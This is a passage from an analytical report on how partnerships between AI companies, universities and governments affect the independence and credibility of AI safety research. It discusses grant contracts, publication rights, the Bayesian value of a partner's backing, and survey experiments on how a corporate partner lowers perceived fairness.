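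The companies' role in selecting projects is less clear. The guidance allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says its grant pays for more projects that had already passed review, without influencing the selection. Both can be true, since OpenAI joined after the applications were submitted. But the two arrangements give projects different degrees of independence. To know which applies to a given project, a reader has to find out who paid for it and whether that funder scored it.

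The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs AISI, has published its standard contract, which covers only the projects it funds. Other funders may use different terms. Under the DSIT contract, researchers own what they produce, but the department gets a permanent, free licence to use, publish and sell it in support of other projects.

The contract is less clear about confidentiality. Researchers may not disclose confidential information "belonging to" the department without its consent, and the definition of confidential information includes anything the two sides develop during the project. Because the researchers own their results, they would have a good argument that they can publish them, but a cautious university lawyer might want written confirmation. When applicants asked, the Alignment Project said that limits on publication would depend on the funder and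 the project, and that projects backed by venture capital might face extra restrictions. It also said that the contract was typically not negotiable.

The grant's terms give DSIT other kinds of influence. It pays monthly in arrears and reviews the grant every month, and either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice. DSIT can also stop payments or demand money back if a researcher's employer takes funding from a body likely to bring the department into disrepute. These are fairly ordinary ways to protect public money, but they would still worry a researcher whose results embarrassed AISI halfway through a project.

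Publicity material has to carry the department's logo, which tells readers who paid but could also pass for approval.

AISI had planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026. According to the Alignment Project's website, a similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who had planned on a second grant would have had to look elsewhere, possibly to the companies.

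### Shared tests and research agendas

Some partnerships produce a common test that many companies can use. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium with members from industry and universities, runs AILuminate, a family of benchmarks (standard tests) for the safety and security of AI models. The first version, released in December 2024, tested chatbots with prompts in 12 hazard categories and graded each one on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. In February 2026, Microsoft and other contributors announced work with institutions in India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to extend AILuminate to more languages and cultures, and to material other than text.

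Members of such a consortium choose the questions together, so no single company can shape the test to suit its own model, as Kakao could have done with AssurAI. The companies may still share an interest in leaving out a hazard that all their products handle badly, and academic members can object only if the consortium's rules give them real votes. A consortium can release some prompts for practice and keep others secret, with the same trade-off as Scale AI's private chemistry questions.

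Academics and companies also draw up research agendas together. After a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) set out priorities for technical safety research. A planning committee of eight academics wrote the draft. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several governments were among those who could comment on it, each in a personal capacity.

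The agenda identifies work that rivals could share without losing an advantage, such as methods for evaluating risks and thresholds for deciding when a risk is too high. It compares AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but exchange safety information. The argument is reasonable, but companies will find it harder to cooperate on studies that might keep a profitable model off the market.

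### Dividing the rights to publish

Academics need publications to advance their careers, and companies want to stop competitors from copying models built on their data. Bergemann and colleagues argue that a standard contract could satisfy both. Their contract, "Protect-the-Business / Open-Source-the-Science" (PBOS), divides the results according to whether they incorporate the company's private data.

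PBOS gives the company everything trained on its private data, because a trained model can reveal information about that data. The university owns the rest and has to release it. Before training, a model consists of an architecture (the plan of its parts and how they connect) and a set of weights that contain no information about the data. Training adjusts the weights to fit the examples, and the weights then hold patterns from them. Someone who has the trained weights can sometimes work out whether a particular person's record was in the data, or even reconstruct the record.

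Bergemann and colleagues call this the boundary between pre-training and post-training, which is confusing because AI developers usually use "pre-training" for the first long stage of training and "post-training" for the later refinement. In PBOS, "pre-training" refers to things that have not been trained on the company's data. A public model that has already learned from billions of web pages is therefore still on the open side of the boundary. It crosses the boundary when someone fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on private data.

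Suppose a university team wants to detect when a chatbot encourages a user's delusions. The chatbot's maker lets the team use a million private conversations. Working on the company's computers, the team fine-tunes a public model into a detector that catches 90% of the harmful replies, while the company's existing filter catches 70%. PBOS would divide the results like this:

| Item | Rights under PBOS |
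|---|---|
| Architecture, training code and scoring method | The university owns and releases them; the company can use them free of charge |
| The public model before fine-tuning | Stays open to everyone |
| A detector trained only on invented conversations | The university can release it |
| The million private conversations | The company keeps them |
| The detector trained on those conversations | The company owns it; the university can use it only for research |
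| The paper reporting the 90% result | The university can publish it after the company's review |

The company would have 30 days to check the paper for private information. If the paper described something patentable, the company could ask for a delay of up to 90 days. It could not block the paper by calling the methods confidential, because the contract would already have classed them as science.

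Bergemann and colleagues say scientists have to help write that definition because lawyers can't easily tell which parts of a project contain private data. The first draft of the marketplace contract would have given the company all results, software and methods from the research. The academics got those terms changed by listing what counted as science: equations, architectures, descriptions of algorithms, and figures that contain no company data.

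That list is more helpful to a team that has invented a better algorithm than to one that has discovered something bad about the company's product. If the detector showed that the chatbot encouraged delusions in 2% of conversations, that figure would come straight from private data and would not be an equation, architecture or algorithm. The university's research licence is meant to let it publish findings, but the company might argue during the review that the figure was private information. A contract for safety research would need to say plainly that the company can't block such a result.

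The result would also be hard to check, so PBOS does more to support the academics' right to publish than to help others confirm their findings. Other researchers could use the published code to train a detector on their own conversations. But they couldn't repeat the test that produced the 90% or the 2%, because the company would have both the conversations and the trained detector.

The case for PBOS comes mainly from one negotiation, and Bergemann and colleagues don't count how many other projects have failed for the same reason. They point out that companies have let their researchers publish architectures while keeping the trained weights private, as DeepMind did with its Go-playing program AlphaGo in 2016 and OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020. Frontier companies have since become more secretive. OpenAI, for example, withheld the architecture of GPT-4 in 2023. An online marketplace may be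 willing to publish an architecture that a frontier company would treat as a trade secret, so PBOS will probably be easier to use with companies that apply AI than with frontier companies.

### The Leiden Declaration

A good template doesn't help much if academics can't insist on it. Mathematicians have tried to deal with this as a profession. After a conference in Leiden in September 2025, a working group spent eight months drafting principles for the use of AI in mathematics. The resulting *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) warns that tight university budgets push researchers into working with technology companies on unequal terms. A company has lawyers and intellectual property specialists, while a mathematician may have only a busy university office to help.

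The declaration asks mathematical organisations and non-profit funders to give researchers access to legal representation and to help draw up codes of professional practice. It advises mathematicians to enter only partnerships that respect the profession's values, including open methods and independent checking. It also calls for public research laboratories that are financially independent of industry, which would give researchers an alternative if a company's terms were poor.

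Alper and colleagues want partnerships to respect the freedom of employees and contributors to speak openly about a company's policies and priorities, a demand that applies especially well to AI safety. A contract might let a researcher publish every experiment but still forbid her to say publicly that the company is releasing its models too quickly.

The declaration can't force a company to accept its principles. Individual mathematicians can sign it, but a company can look for one who hasn't. It would have more effect if universities refused contracts that broke its principles, or if funders considered those principles when awarding grants, as the declaration recommends. Safety researchers could copy the approach, though many of them would have less bargaining power because they need access to a frontier model more than a mathematician does.

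### Terms a reader can check

Some of the terms that affect independence appear in a paper's disclosure statement or a funder's published rules, and others only in the contract. The most useful things to look for are:

- whether the company can stop a paper or only delay it, for how long and on what grounds;
- whether the right to publish covers unwelcome findings about the company's own product as well as new methods;
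- who chose the project, and whether the companies that paid for it helped to score the proposals;
- whether the academics could analyse all the relevant data or only a selection that the company had made;
- whether the company can cut off money or model access before the work is finished;
- whether other researchers can get enough of the data, code and models to repeat the main result;
- whether the academics can criticise the company in public;
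- whether the authors list their company posts, shares and other funding.

The right to publish probably matters most, because researchers who have it can at least tell readers about the other restrictions. A fixed limit on the company's review, such as 30 days, is much better than a promise not to delay a paper "unreasonably", because the promise leaves researchers to argue each case with a company whose cooperation they still need.

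Partners could settle many of these questions by publishing the contract with the trade secrets removed. DSIT's standard terms allow the department to publish its grant agreements this way. If a company and a university advertise their partnership but won't release even the clause on publication, readers shouldn't assume that the clause is generous.

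## Why each party joins, and when its backing is informative

Universities accept restrictive contracts, and companies let in outsiders who might embarrass them, because each has something the other can't easily get. *Bridging Boundaries* (Menking, Elswah and colleagues, 2025) compares the incentives of researchers in universities, companies, governments and non-profit groups who work on "trust and safety", the study of how people abuse online services to harm others. The paper draws on its seven authors' experience of working across sectors, so it offers informed advice rather than measurements. It is still useful for AI safety, where companies also hold most of the data that researchers want.

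### What each party gains and risks

An academic's career depends on publications, citations and grants. Few academics have access to a company's data or can afford a study with very many participants. Grants are hard to get: the US National Science Foundation, a major public funder, generally approves fewer than 30% of applications. A company partner can provide data and money. But the academic risks spending years on a project that the company then drops, and colleagues may doubt the findings because the company paid for them.

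Companies reward their researchers for work that helps the business, such as retaining users, and discourage them from publishing findings that could hurt profits. A university can supply theory and methods, and its name makes the results look less self-serving. It can also run a study that the company's lawyers wouldn't let the company run itself. By working with a university, the company risks leaks to competitors and an unwelcome result that it can't suppress.

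Companies may also hope to influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who said the companies wanted profit, light and predictable regulation, and "to look good". These are outsiders' opinions, because the researchers did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

Officials need evidence they can turn into policy and defend in public, and they often have to get specialists and data from elsewhere. Government researchers usually need clearance to publish, so their partners have to accept political timing. The government risks appearing to favour one company and, as with testing agreements, coming to depend on that company's goodwill.

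Non-profit groups depend on grants and media attention. Many lack an ethics board or peer review, so readers may take their work less seriously, and a university partner can help them gain credibility. Non-profits contribute close ties to the people a technology harms. But a group that raises money by campaigning against a company may lose donors if it works with that company.

### The case for partnership

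Supporters of partnerships argue that they give researchers access to information, and that without a joint study the company will often do the research alone, or nobody will do it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, explain that a thorough evaluation needs information from the developer about how it built and tested a model, and from the organisations that use it. They quote a warning from a Virginia State University report that evaluators who see only what a developer chooses to show them are "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

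Partnerships can also give each party expertise it lacks. Wei and colleagues worry about industry influence but call some industry participation in policy inevitable and desirable, because regulators need technical knowledge and insight into the companies. Menking and colleagues argue that each sector has blind spots. University theories may not fit how people use a product, and company studies may overlook its effects on a community.

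Partners can also check each other's work. An engineer might notice that a badly configured test caused an apparent safety flaw, and an academic might notice that the company's sample leaves out the users most at risk. Menking and colleagues recommend working across sectors when research "needs to be trusted, applied broadly, or cover blind spots", but they give no evidence that partnerships make people trust research more.

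Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), who are strong critics of industry influence, say in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that they don't want an absolute firewall between universities and industry. Partnerships give academics data they would otherwise never see, and they help academic ideas reach products.

### The case against

Technology companies control the data about their products, pay for much of the research on them, and could face regulation because of what that research finds. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that companies in this position can distort a whole field without anyone cheating. They call one way this can happen "industrial selection".

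A contract that guarantees researchers the right to publish can't prevent a company from skewing a field by funding people whose results it is likely to welcome. Suppose 100 honest researchers study chatbots. Half use methods that tend to find harm, and half use methods that tend to miss it. A company funds only researchers in the second group and doesn't interfere with their work. They publish more, win more grants, and eventually edit the journals and review other people's papers. The field comes to think chatbots are safer than they are, though nobody has changed their mind or hidden a result.

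Critics also object that companies use their partners' reputations to look more credible. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call a project "performative collaboration" when a company sets it up mainly for its own purposes, such as good press or relief from political pressure, and they compare the practice to greenwashing.

One example is a partnership between Meta and the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research. Four selected laboratories will get data about teenage users, but they can't ask for the posts those teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that "eating disorder adjacent content" made up 10.5% of the feeds of teenagers with body-image problems, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. If such posts do harm, the joint study can't detect it, however openly the laboratories work, and a reassuring result would still have their names on it.

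The broadest objection is that partnerships lead to capture. Wei and colleagues say regulatory capture occurs only when industry influence leads to a policy that goes against the public interest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture need not involve corruption. Officials who work beside a company's staff may come to share their view of which risks matter.

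*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives reasons to expect regulatory capture in AI: the technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Influencing academia is one way companies can achieve it. In 10 of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts said companies affect policy this way. One expert said a company needn't pay academics to change their views when it can promote those who already agree with it.

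Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, call regulatory capture an emergency. They list 27 mechanisms, including research funding and "ethics washing", in which a company claims to protect safety but does little about it. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

That count shows that journalists often report such tactics, but it doesn't measure how often the tactics work, and the researchers say they can't establish cause and effect. The count also depends heavily on which articles they read. They found lobbying in 40% of the 25 articles from their own collection on the subject, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024, before the first American testing agreements, did not think that US AI policy had been captured, though many were worried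 about the amount of industry influence.

The two sides disagree partly about what would happen without the partnership. If the company's data would otherwise stay closed, a limited joint study is probably better than none. But if a law could open the data, as the EU's Digital Services Act is starting to do for online platforms, a voluntary partnership may do harm by making the law seem unnecessary.

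### Backing as a signal

Every partner has its own reasons to join, so its backing doesn't prove that a project is sound, meaning that its findings deserve belief. Its backing can still be evidence, and that evidence is stronger if the partner would have been unlikely to back the project had it been unsound.

Let *a* be the probability that a partner would back a sound project, and *b* the probability that it would back an unsound one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

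odds that the project is sound, after backing = odds before × *a*/*b*

If half of 200 projects are sound, a selective partner (*a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.3) backs 90 of the sound projects and 30 of the unsound ones. Of the 120 it backs, 90 are sound, so its backing raises the probability that a project is sound from 0.5 to 0.75. A partner that joins almost anything (*a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.85) backs 95 sound projects and 85 unsound ones. Its backing raises the probability only to 0.53, however famous it is.

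These figures are invented, and readers seldom know a real partner's *a* and *b*. But the formula shows why dependence matters. If hope of another grant made the selective partner willing to back 60% of unsound projects instead of 30%, its backing would raise the probability to only 0.6, though the announcement would look the same.

A partner's backing is evidence that a project is sound only if the partner accepts sound projects more often than unsound ones. A funder that accepts 5% of each has a low acceptance rate, but its approval provides no such evidence. The Alignment Project's low acceptance rate, for example, doesn't show how well its panel could tell good research from bad.

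When a project has several partners, the result depends on how they decided and on how many others the company asked. The table again starts from even odds, and every partner in it is selective.

| What the reader knows | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the project is sound |
|---|---|---|
| One partner backs it | 3 | 0.75 |
| Three partners back it, each after its own check | 27 | 0.96 |
| Three partners back it, but two merely followed the first | 3 | 0.75 |
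| The company asked five partners and names only one that agreed | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| The company asked five partners and reports that three agreed and two refused | 0.55 | 0.36 |

When the company names only one of the five, the reader learns only that at least one agreed. For a sound project, this is almost certain. For an unsound project, the chance that all five refuse is 0.7 to the fifth power, or 0.17, so the chance that at least one agrees is 0.83. The same announcement is therefore nearly as likely for an unsound project as for a sound one.

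A selective partner refuses 10% of sound projects and 70% of unsound ones, so each refusal divides the odds that a project is sound by seven. A project with three backers and two known refusals is therefore less likely to be sound than one with a single backer and no refusals. If the company had to disclose that four of the five partners had refused, the probability that its project is sound would fall to about 0.001.

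The number of partners a project has is therefore less informative than whom those partners have turned down, whether each did its own checking, and who else the company asked.

### Why these conditions are hard to meet in AI

Readers rarely see refusals because companies control most of the process. Kalkar and colleagues report that outside evaluators usually work on frontier models only when the company invites or pays them, and that the company sets the terms either way. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" independent evaluators and give them access like that of employees. By mid-October, disputes had already arisen over what the evaluators could publish.

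Kalkar and colleagues propose that a separate fund assign the evaluators and pay them for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they conclude. Evaluators would record their plan before testing. They could publish a finding of "insufficient evidence", so a company would gain nothing by withholding information. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in a larger role for outside evaluators. But their proposal would make failures and refusals much easier to see.

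Independent checking is also difficult because the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps with the companies' own staff. Kalkar and colleagues cite concerns that evaluators and company staff share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. If three evaluators all miss the same kind of fault, using all three adds little to using one, even if each runs its own tests.

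*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts in the field also own shares in frontier companies. It recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, that everyone else involved disclose theirs, and that people wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit.

For government testing, *a* and *b* are almost equal because AISI tests frontier models whether they turn out well or badly, so only the test results are informative.

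The formula also treats a project's soundness as fixed, so it leaves out the improvements partners make during the project. A partner that finds a fault and gets the company to fix it has made the product safer. Even a partner that joins every project can do this, so its involvement may improve a project while giving readers very little evidence that the project is sound.

### Judging how the work was done

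Few people could make such a calculation about a real project. According to the theory of fair procedure, when people can't judge a result, they may instead judge how somebody reached it. Early research in this field found that people care about having a say, even when the decision goes against them. This challenged the idea that they care mainly about what they get, such as their pay.

*Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence* summarises the theory and applies it to research partnerships. Leventhal, one of its founders, proposed that people consider a process fair when the decision-makers seem to:

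- guard against their own bias;
- give accurate information to the people affected;
- apply the same rules to everyone, and keep to them over time;
- hear the people affected;
- allow mistakes to be corrected;
- behave ethically.

Tyler, another leading researcher, put more weight on whether decision-makers seem neutral, mean well and respect people's rights. The measure of perceived fairness in Besley and colleagues' trans-fat experiment comes from this tradition.

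Fairness seems to work as a mental shortcut that matters most when people see no clearly correct answer. A committed opponent of abortion won't accept a decision in favour of it just because a committee followed good procedures. A well-run safety study would probably do just as little to persuade someone who believes nobody should build powerful AI. There is also evidence that fair procedures have more effect when people see the decision-maker as one of their own group, so a national testing institute might reassure its own citizens more than foreigners.

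Suppose a university joins a company's safety project. On the signalling account, observers should become much more confident that the project is sound if the university often turns down weak projects and has checked this one itself. Their confidence should barely change if the university accepts nearly every offer, or if four other universities refused first. It should fall if companies offer universities the most money when they have something to hide, because the university would then be more likely to join an unsound project than a sound one.

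The theory of fair procedure predicts that people will find a project more believable if they see the university as neutral and able to restrain the company, even if its researchers check nothing. The effect may be small, because people can still imagine the company getting its way. Public promises, such as an independent advisory board or open data, should help because they appear to guard against bias. On the signalling account, a promise helps only if it would be harder to make for an unsound project. A promise to open all the data is therefore more informative than a promise to appoint an advisory board, because almost any company can appoint a board, but open data could expose a company with something to hide.

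Signalling theory thus helps explain whether a partner's backing is reliable, while the theory of fair procedure helps explain whether people find it credible. A company that hides refusals can make the backing less reliable without making it less credible. If it asks five selective partners and names one, a reader who assumes that it asked only that one will put the probability at 0.75 instead of the correct 0.55, and the process will look as fair as if nobody had refused.

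## Experiments that vary who the research partners are

If people judge a project by whether its members seem able to restrain one another, a company's research should become more believable when a university or government agency joins in. Besley and colleagues tested this in three online experiments in 2015, starting with the trans-fat study. Although all three were about food and Kellogg's was the only company in them, they come closest to testing the partnerships that AI companies announce, because different participants read about the same project with different partners.

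### How the company affected opinions

The partners in Study 1, on trans fats, were Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and a non-profit, the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS). The researchers had picked organisations that students viewed more favourably than similar ones, so Kellogg's had a fairly good reputation for a food company. Participants rated fairness and legitimacy on scales from 1 to 7.

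Including Kellogg's lowered perceived fairness by 0.92 points, and including UCS raised it by 0.41. The effects of Purdue (+0.21) and the CDC (−0.02) were not statistically significant.

Study 2 had 627 participants and was about a more hopeful question, whether new genetically modified grains designed to absorb less toxic material from the soil might be good for people's health. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced the CDC. Kellogg's lowered perceived fairness by 0.73 points and UCS raised it by 0.27. Purdue (+0.18) and the FDA (−0.03) again had no significant effect.

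Seven of the 15 combinations of partners left out Kellogg's, and each had a counterpart that differed only by including it. In both studies, adding Kellogg's lowered the average fairness rating in all seven pairs, by between 0.23 and 1.24 points. But people who read the same description still disagreed a great deal. The choice of partners explained only 15% of the variation in fairness ratings in Study 1 and 9% in Study 2.

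Kellogg's involvement also made people less willing to use the results. In Study 1, each additional point of perceived fairness was associated with 0.66 more points of perceived legitimacy, so a loss of 0.92 points in fairness implies a loss of about 0.61 in legitimacy. Once the researchers accounted for the effect of fairness, Kellogg's involvement made no further significant difference. The same calculation for Study 2 gives a loss of 0.44 points in legitimacy.

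This pattern fits the theory of fair procedure, but participants answered both sets of questions in one sitting. Someone who dislikes food companies might have given low marks on both without first deciding that the research would be unfair.

Having the CDC as a partner raised the project's perceived legitimacy by 0.28 points in Study 1 but didn't make the project seem fairer. Perhaps people thought research involving a health agency deserved the government's attention, which was part of the legitimacy measure. Having the FDA as a partner had no such effect in Study 2, so it would be risky to expect one from a government AI institute.

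### Whether other partners make up for the company

The table gives average ratings for the most relevant combinations. "Agency" means the CDC in Study 1 and the FDA in Study 2.

| Partners | Fairness, Study 1 | Legitimacy, Study 1 | Fairness, Study 2 | Legitimacy, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 | 3.31 | 3.95 | 4.47 |
| Kellogg's and Purdue | 4.23 | 3.92 | 4.20 | 4.33 |
| Kellogg's, Purdue and agency | 4.23 | 4.44 | 3.95 | 4.21 |
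| All four | 4.56 | 4.40 | 4.80 | 4.98 |
| Purdue, agency and UCS | 5.29 | 5.02 | 5.03 | 5.23 |
| Purdue alone | 5.17 | 4.56 | 5.05 | 4.98 |

The third row most closely matches an AI safety partnership between a company, a university and a government body. Compared with Kellogg's alone, this trio scored 0.59 points higher for fairness in Study 1 and the same in Study 2. Its legitimacy score was 1.13 points higher in Study 1 and 0.26 points lower in Study 2. None of these differences was significant.

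The full set of four did better, with fairness ratings 0.92 and 0.85 points above those for Kellogg's alone, but it still scored below Purdue alone. The next table shows the size of these gaps and which were statistically significant.

| Comparison | Fairness, Study 1 | Legitimacy, Study 1 | Fairness, Study 2 | Legitimacy, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue alone above Kellogg's alone | 1.53, significant | 1.25, significant | 1.10, significant | 0.51, not significant |
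| All four above Kellogg's alone | 0.92, significant | 1.09, not significant | 0.85, not significant | 0.51, not significant |
| Purdue alone above all four | 0.61, not significant | 0.16, not significant | 0.25, not significant | 0.00, not significant |

One of these significance results is doubtful. Besley and colleagues mark the gap of 0.92 between all four partners and Kellogg's alone as significant, but in the same table they mark a gap of 1.22 between two larger groups as not significant. However, the four partners gained almost the same amount in two separate samples, which is better evidence of a real improvement than either result alone.

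The last row doesn't show that four partners are as credible as a university. Fifteen groups make 105 possible pairs, so the researchers used strict tests to avoid mistaking chance differences for real ones. The groups were also small, with 26 to 50 people each. Reliably detecting a half-point difference between two groups would take more than 100 people in each, even without the stricter tests.

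The estimates for each partner are more informative because they use data from every participant. Together, Purdue, the agency and UCS raised the project's perceived fairness by 0.60 points in Study 1 and 0.42 in Study 2. That would offset roughly three fifths of the drop from including Kellogg's, and about two thirds of the gain came from UCS. A varied set of partners therefore seems to have made the company's project look fairer, but not as fair as it would have looked without the company.

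If partners reassure people by keeping a company in check, they should help more when a company is involved. Besley and colleagues looked for such combined effects and found no substantial ones. In Study 1, including UCS raised the average by about 0.4 points whether or not Kellogg's was involved. In Study 2, including UCS raised the average by about 0.4 points with Kellogg's and 0.1 without, a difference that could be a small sign of this effect or just chance. The researchers warn against treating their result as strong evidence that combinations don't matter.

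### What participants wrote

Study 3 returned to trans fats and asked 222 people to describe the partnership's strengths and weaknesses. Of those whose version included Kellogg's, 77% wrote something negative and 54% something positive. Without Kellogg's, 28% wrote something negative and 79% something positive.

Among people who read about Kellogg's, 69% described it as a problem, often because they expected it to distort or hide results to protect its profits. One was reminded of the tobacco industry. But 30% thought the other partners might restrain the company at least somewhat. They seemed more confident that Purdue could do this than that the CDC or UCS could, and a few thought Kellogg's could easily manipulate the other partners, especially the CDC.

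One researcher chose the themes and sorted the comments, so the exact percentages depend on his judgement. His judgement is less likely to explain the large gap in negative comments.

Besley told Michigan State University, his employer, that "you can't just add organizations from various sectors" and hope people will expect them to balance each other. This fairly summarizes how most participants felt, though nearly a third of those who read about Kellogg's saw some kind of check. People may be more impressed by rules that limit what a company can do than by the mere presence of partners.

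### Promises of independence and openness

Besley's team tested three such rules in two larger experiments, published in 2019 as *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*. The project was again about trans fats, but this time the description added that critics had blamed conflicts of interest for possible errors in earlier research. Some participants then read about one of these safeguards:

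- an arm's-length contract, which gave the university scientists sole control over the study's design, interpretation and publication;
- an independent advisory board, with members from government, industry, non-profits and other universities, which would give guidance on the same matters;
- open data, meaning that the partners would release all their data and analyses at the end.

The first experiment had 1,263 participants and four sets of partners. The average fairness rating was highest for Purdue and UCS. It was 1.02 points lower for Purdue and Kellogg's, 1.27 lower for UCS and Kellogg's, and 0.96 lower for all three. Adding UCS to Purdue and Kellogg's therefore raised the rating by only 0.06 points. Adding Purdue to UCS and Kellogg's raised it by 0.31, but the ranges of uncertainty overlapped slightly. The researchers concluded that a second partner from outside industry brings a company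 little benefit.

This weakens the suggestion in the 2015 results that adding a third partner improves credibility. In Study 1, the partnership of Kellogg's, Purdue and UCS scored 4.82, well above the 4.23 for Kellogg's and Purdue, but only 26 people rated the trio. In the later experiment, 82 people rated the same trio with no safeguards, and it averaged 4.32, compared with 4.35 for Kellogg's and Purdue. The later description drew attention to conflicts of interest, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a company would be unwise to count on a third partner to improve its credibility.

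Across all four sets of partners, the arm's-length contract raised perceived fairness by 0.42 points and the advisory board by 0.28. Open data raised it by 0.17, which was not significant. The safeguards had much less influence than the presence of Kellogg's. Purdue and UCS with no safeguard scored 5.70, significantly higher than every version that included Kellogg's. The highest-scoring of these, all three partners with an arm's-length contract, scored 4.96.

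The second experiment had 1,076 participants. It paired Purdue with either Kellogg's or UCS and varied the safeguards from none to all three. The table compares the two experiments for projects by Purdue and Kellogg's, and its last row shows the project without a company.

| Project | Fairness, first experiment | Fairness, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Purdue and Kellogg's, no safeguard | 4.35 | 4.45 |
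| With an arm's-length contract | 4.78 | 4.88 |
| With an advisory board | 4.68 | 4.61 |
| With open data | 4.68 | 5.17 |
| Purdue and UCS, no safeguard | 5.70 | 5.81 |

The arm's-length contract added 0.43 points in both experiments, just under a third of the gap between the projects with and without a company. Open data added 0.33 points in the first experiment and 0.72 in the second, where its effect was significant and the advisory board's was not. Open data's lead over the board in the second experiment fits the signalling account, but the safeguards came in a different order in the first, and the researchers advise against ranking them.

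One safeguard raised the average fairness score of the project between Purdue and Kellogg's by 0.41 points compared with none. A second safeguard added another 0.05 points and a third added 0.10, but neither gain was significant. The researchers write that all three together made no substantive difference compared with none, but this seems too pessimistic, since the average was 5.01 with all three and 4.45 with none. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that safeguards after the first add little.

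Perhaps one safeguard was enough to show that the partners took bias seriously. Participants also had only a few sentences to judge from, and couldn't see whether the partners would keep their promises. In a real project, two safeguards might address different problems. An arm's-length contract stops a company from blocking a paper, and open data lets outsiders find mistakes in it. Each safeguard could therefore make a project more reliable, even if only the first made it more credible.

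Openness had a similarly modest effect in a 2018 experiment on genetically modified food. The 1,097 American participants read press releases, most of which announced a more nutritious soybean from either a university department or an invented company called Virens. Some versions said the organisation had joined with the Center for Open Science, the non-profit that later worked with Meta on teenagers' data, and would now register its studies in advance, publish its data and explain its methods.

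People trusted the university more than the company on every measure. The openness statement made the organisation seem more credible and reduced scepticism about its researchers, but people did not rate the researchers as more competent or better intentioned. Nearly half the participants believed that scientists usually have to publish their data, and only a fifth knew that they don't, so the company was promising something many readers already took for granted. The experiment can't separate the effect of the promises from that of the non-profit's name, because the two always appeared together.

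### Control over data and publication

AI safety researchers often depend on a company for data or model access as well as money. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such dependence matters to readers. Economists and a representative sample of Americans read about a published paper's finding and said how much they believed it. They then learned of a possible conflict of interest, chosen at random, and said how it changed their view.

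A conflict of interest reduced trust by 28% on average, but a company's control over the data could reduce it much more. Trust fell by 20% when the data were private, whatever the paper had found, and by 27% when the result also suited the company that supplied the data. Trust fell by 52% if the company had kept the right to review the results, but rose by 12% if it had given up that right.

The size of a payment mattered less. A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced trust by 37%, and a fee of $1 million reduced it by 44%. A small grant from an AI company might therefore reduce a researcher's credibility nearly as much as a large one, though a consulting fee may look worse than a research grant.

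These percentages probably overstate how much a conflict affects people who read a paper in the ordinary way. Barrios and colleagues asked respondents for their opinion, pointed out a conflict and asked again, which hints that the conflict should matter. The comparison between different terms is more useful, since all respondents got the same sort of hint.

The result for review rights suggests that even a limited review, like the one in the PBOS contract, could count against an AI partnership's paper. Readers who hear only that the company reviewed the paper may assume that the company approved its conclusions. Partners could reduce that suspicion by publishing the clause that limits the review.

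Ties to a government may reduce readers' trust, but they seem to reduce it less than ties to a company do. In an earlier draft of the paper, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024) reported that trust fell by 28% when the author had been an expert witness for a private plaintiff, but by 15% when the author had done so for the US Justice Department.

A company can also fund research through another organisation. *The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science* describes a survey experiment from October 2020 about the tobacco company Philip Morris International and the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, a research body the company funded. People who read about the foundation trusted its science more than others trusted the company's. When they learned who funded the foundation, they became less confident in its honesty and findings, but not in its scientists' competence.

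The AI Safety Fund's donors are public, whereas the tobacco industry has hidden its role as a funder. But a reader who sees only the fund's name in a paper may not know that AI companies contribute to it or that their association runs it. Some of the credibility such a fund gives a project may depend on readers not knowing this.

### When people know what the research found

The experiments by Besley's team described research that had not yet happened, and people may care less about the partners once they know the conclusion. Árvai, Gray and colleagues tested this with invented boards advising the US Environmental Protection Agency in *Industry-Dominated Science Advisory Boards Are Perceived To Be Legitimate* (2020). The boards had different shares of academic and industry scientists, and participants learned what each board had recommended.

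Participants were more satisfied with a board, and saw it as more legitimate, when it recommended stricter control of a risk. The mix of scientists on the board had no effect on either rating. Participants did notice who was on the board, since they thought boards dominated by industry were more eager to protect business, but they still accepted those boards' strict advice.

Árvai and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people judge how well a board has deliberated by whether it reaches the conclusion they think it should. That would be discouraging for an AI company, because people would believe a joint report on its model if it confirmed their fears and doubt it otherwise. Another possible reason is that a warning is more convincing when it comes from people with a motive to keep quiet. But strict advice should then have helped industry boards more than academic ones, and the researchers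 report no sign of that.

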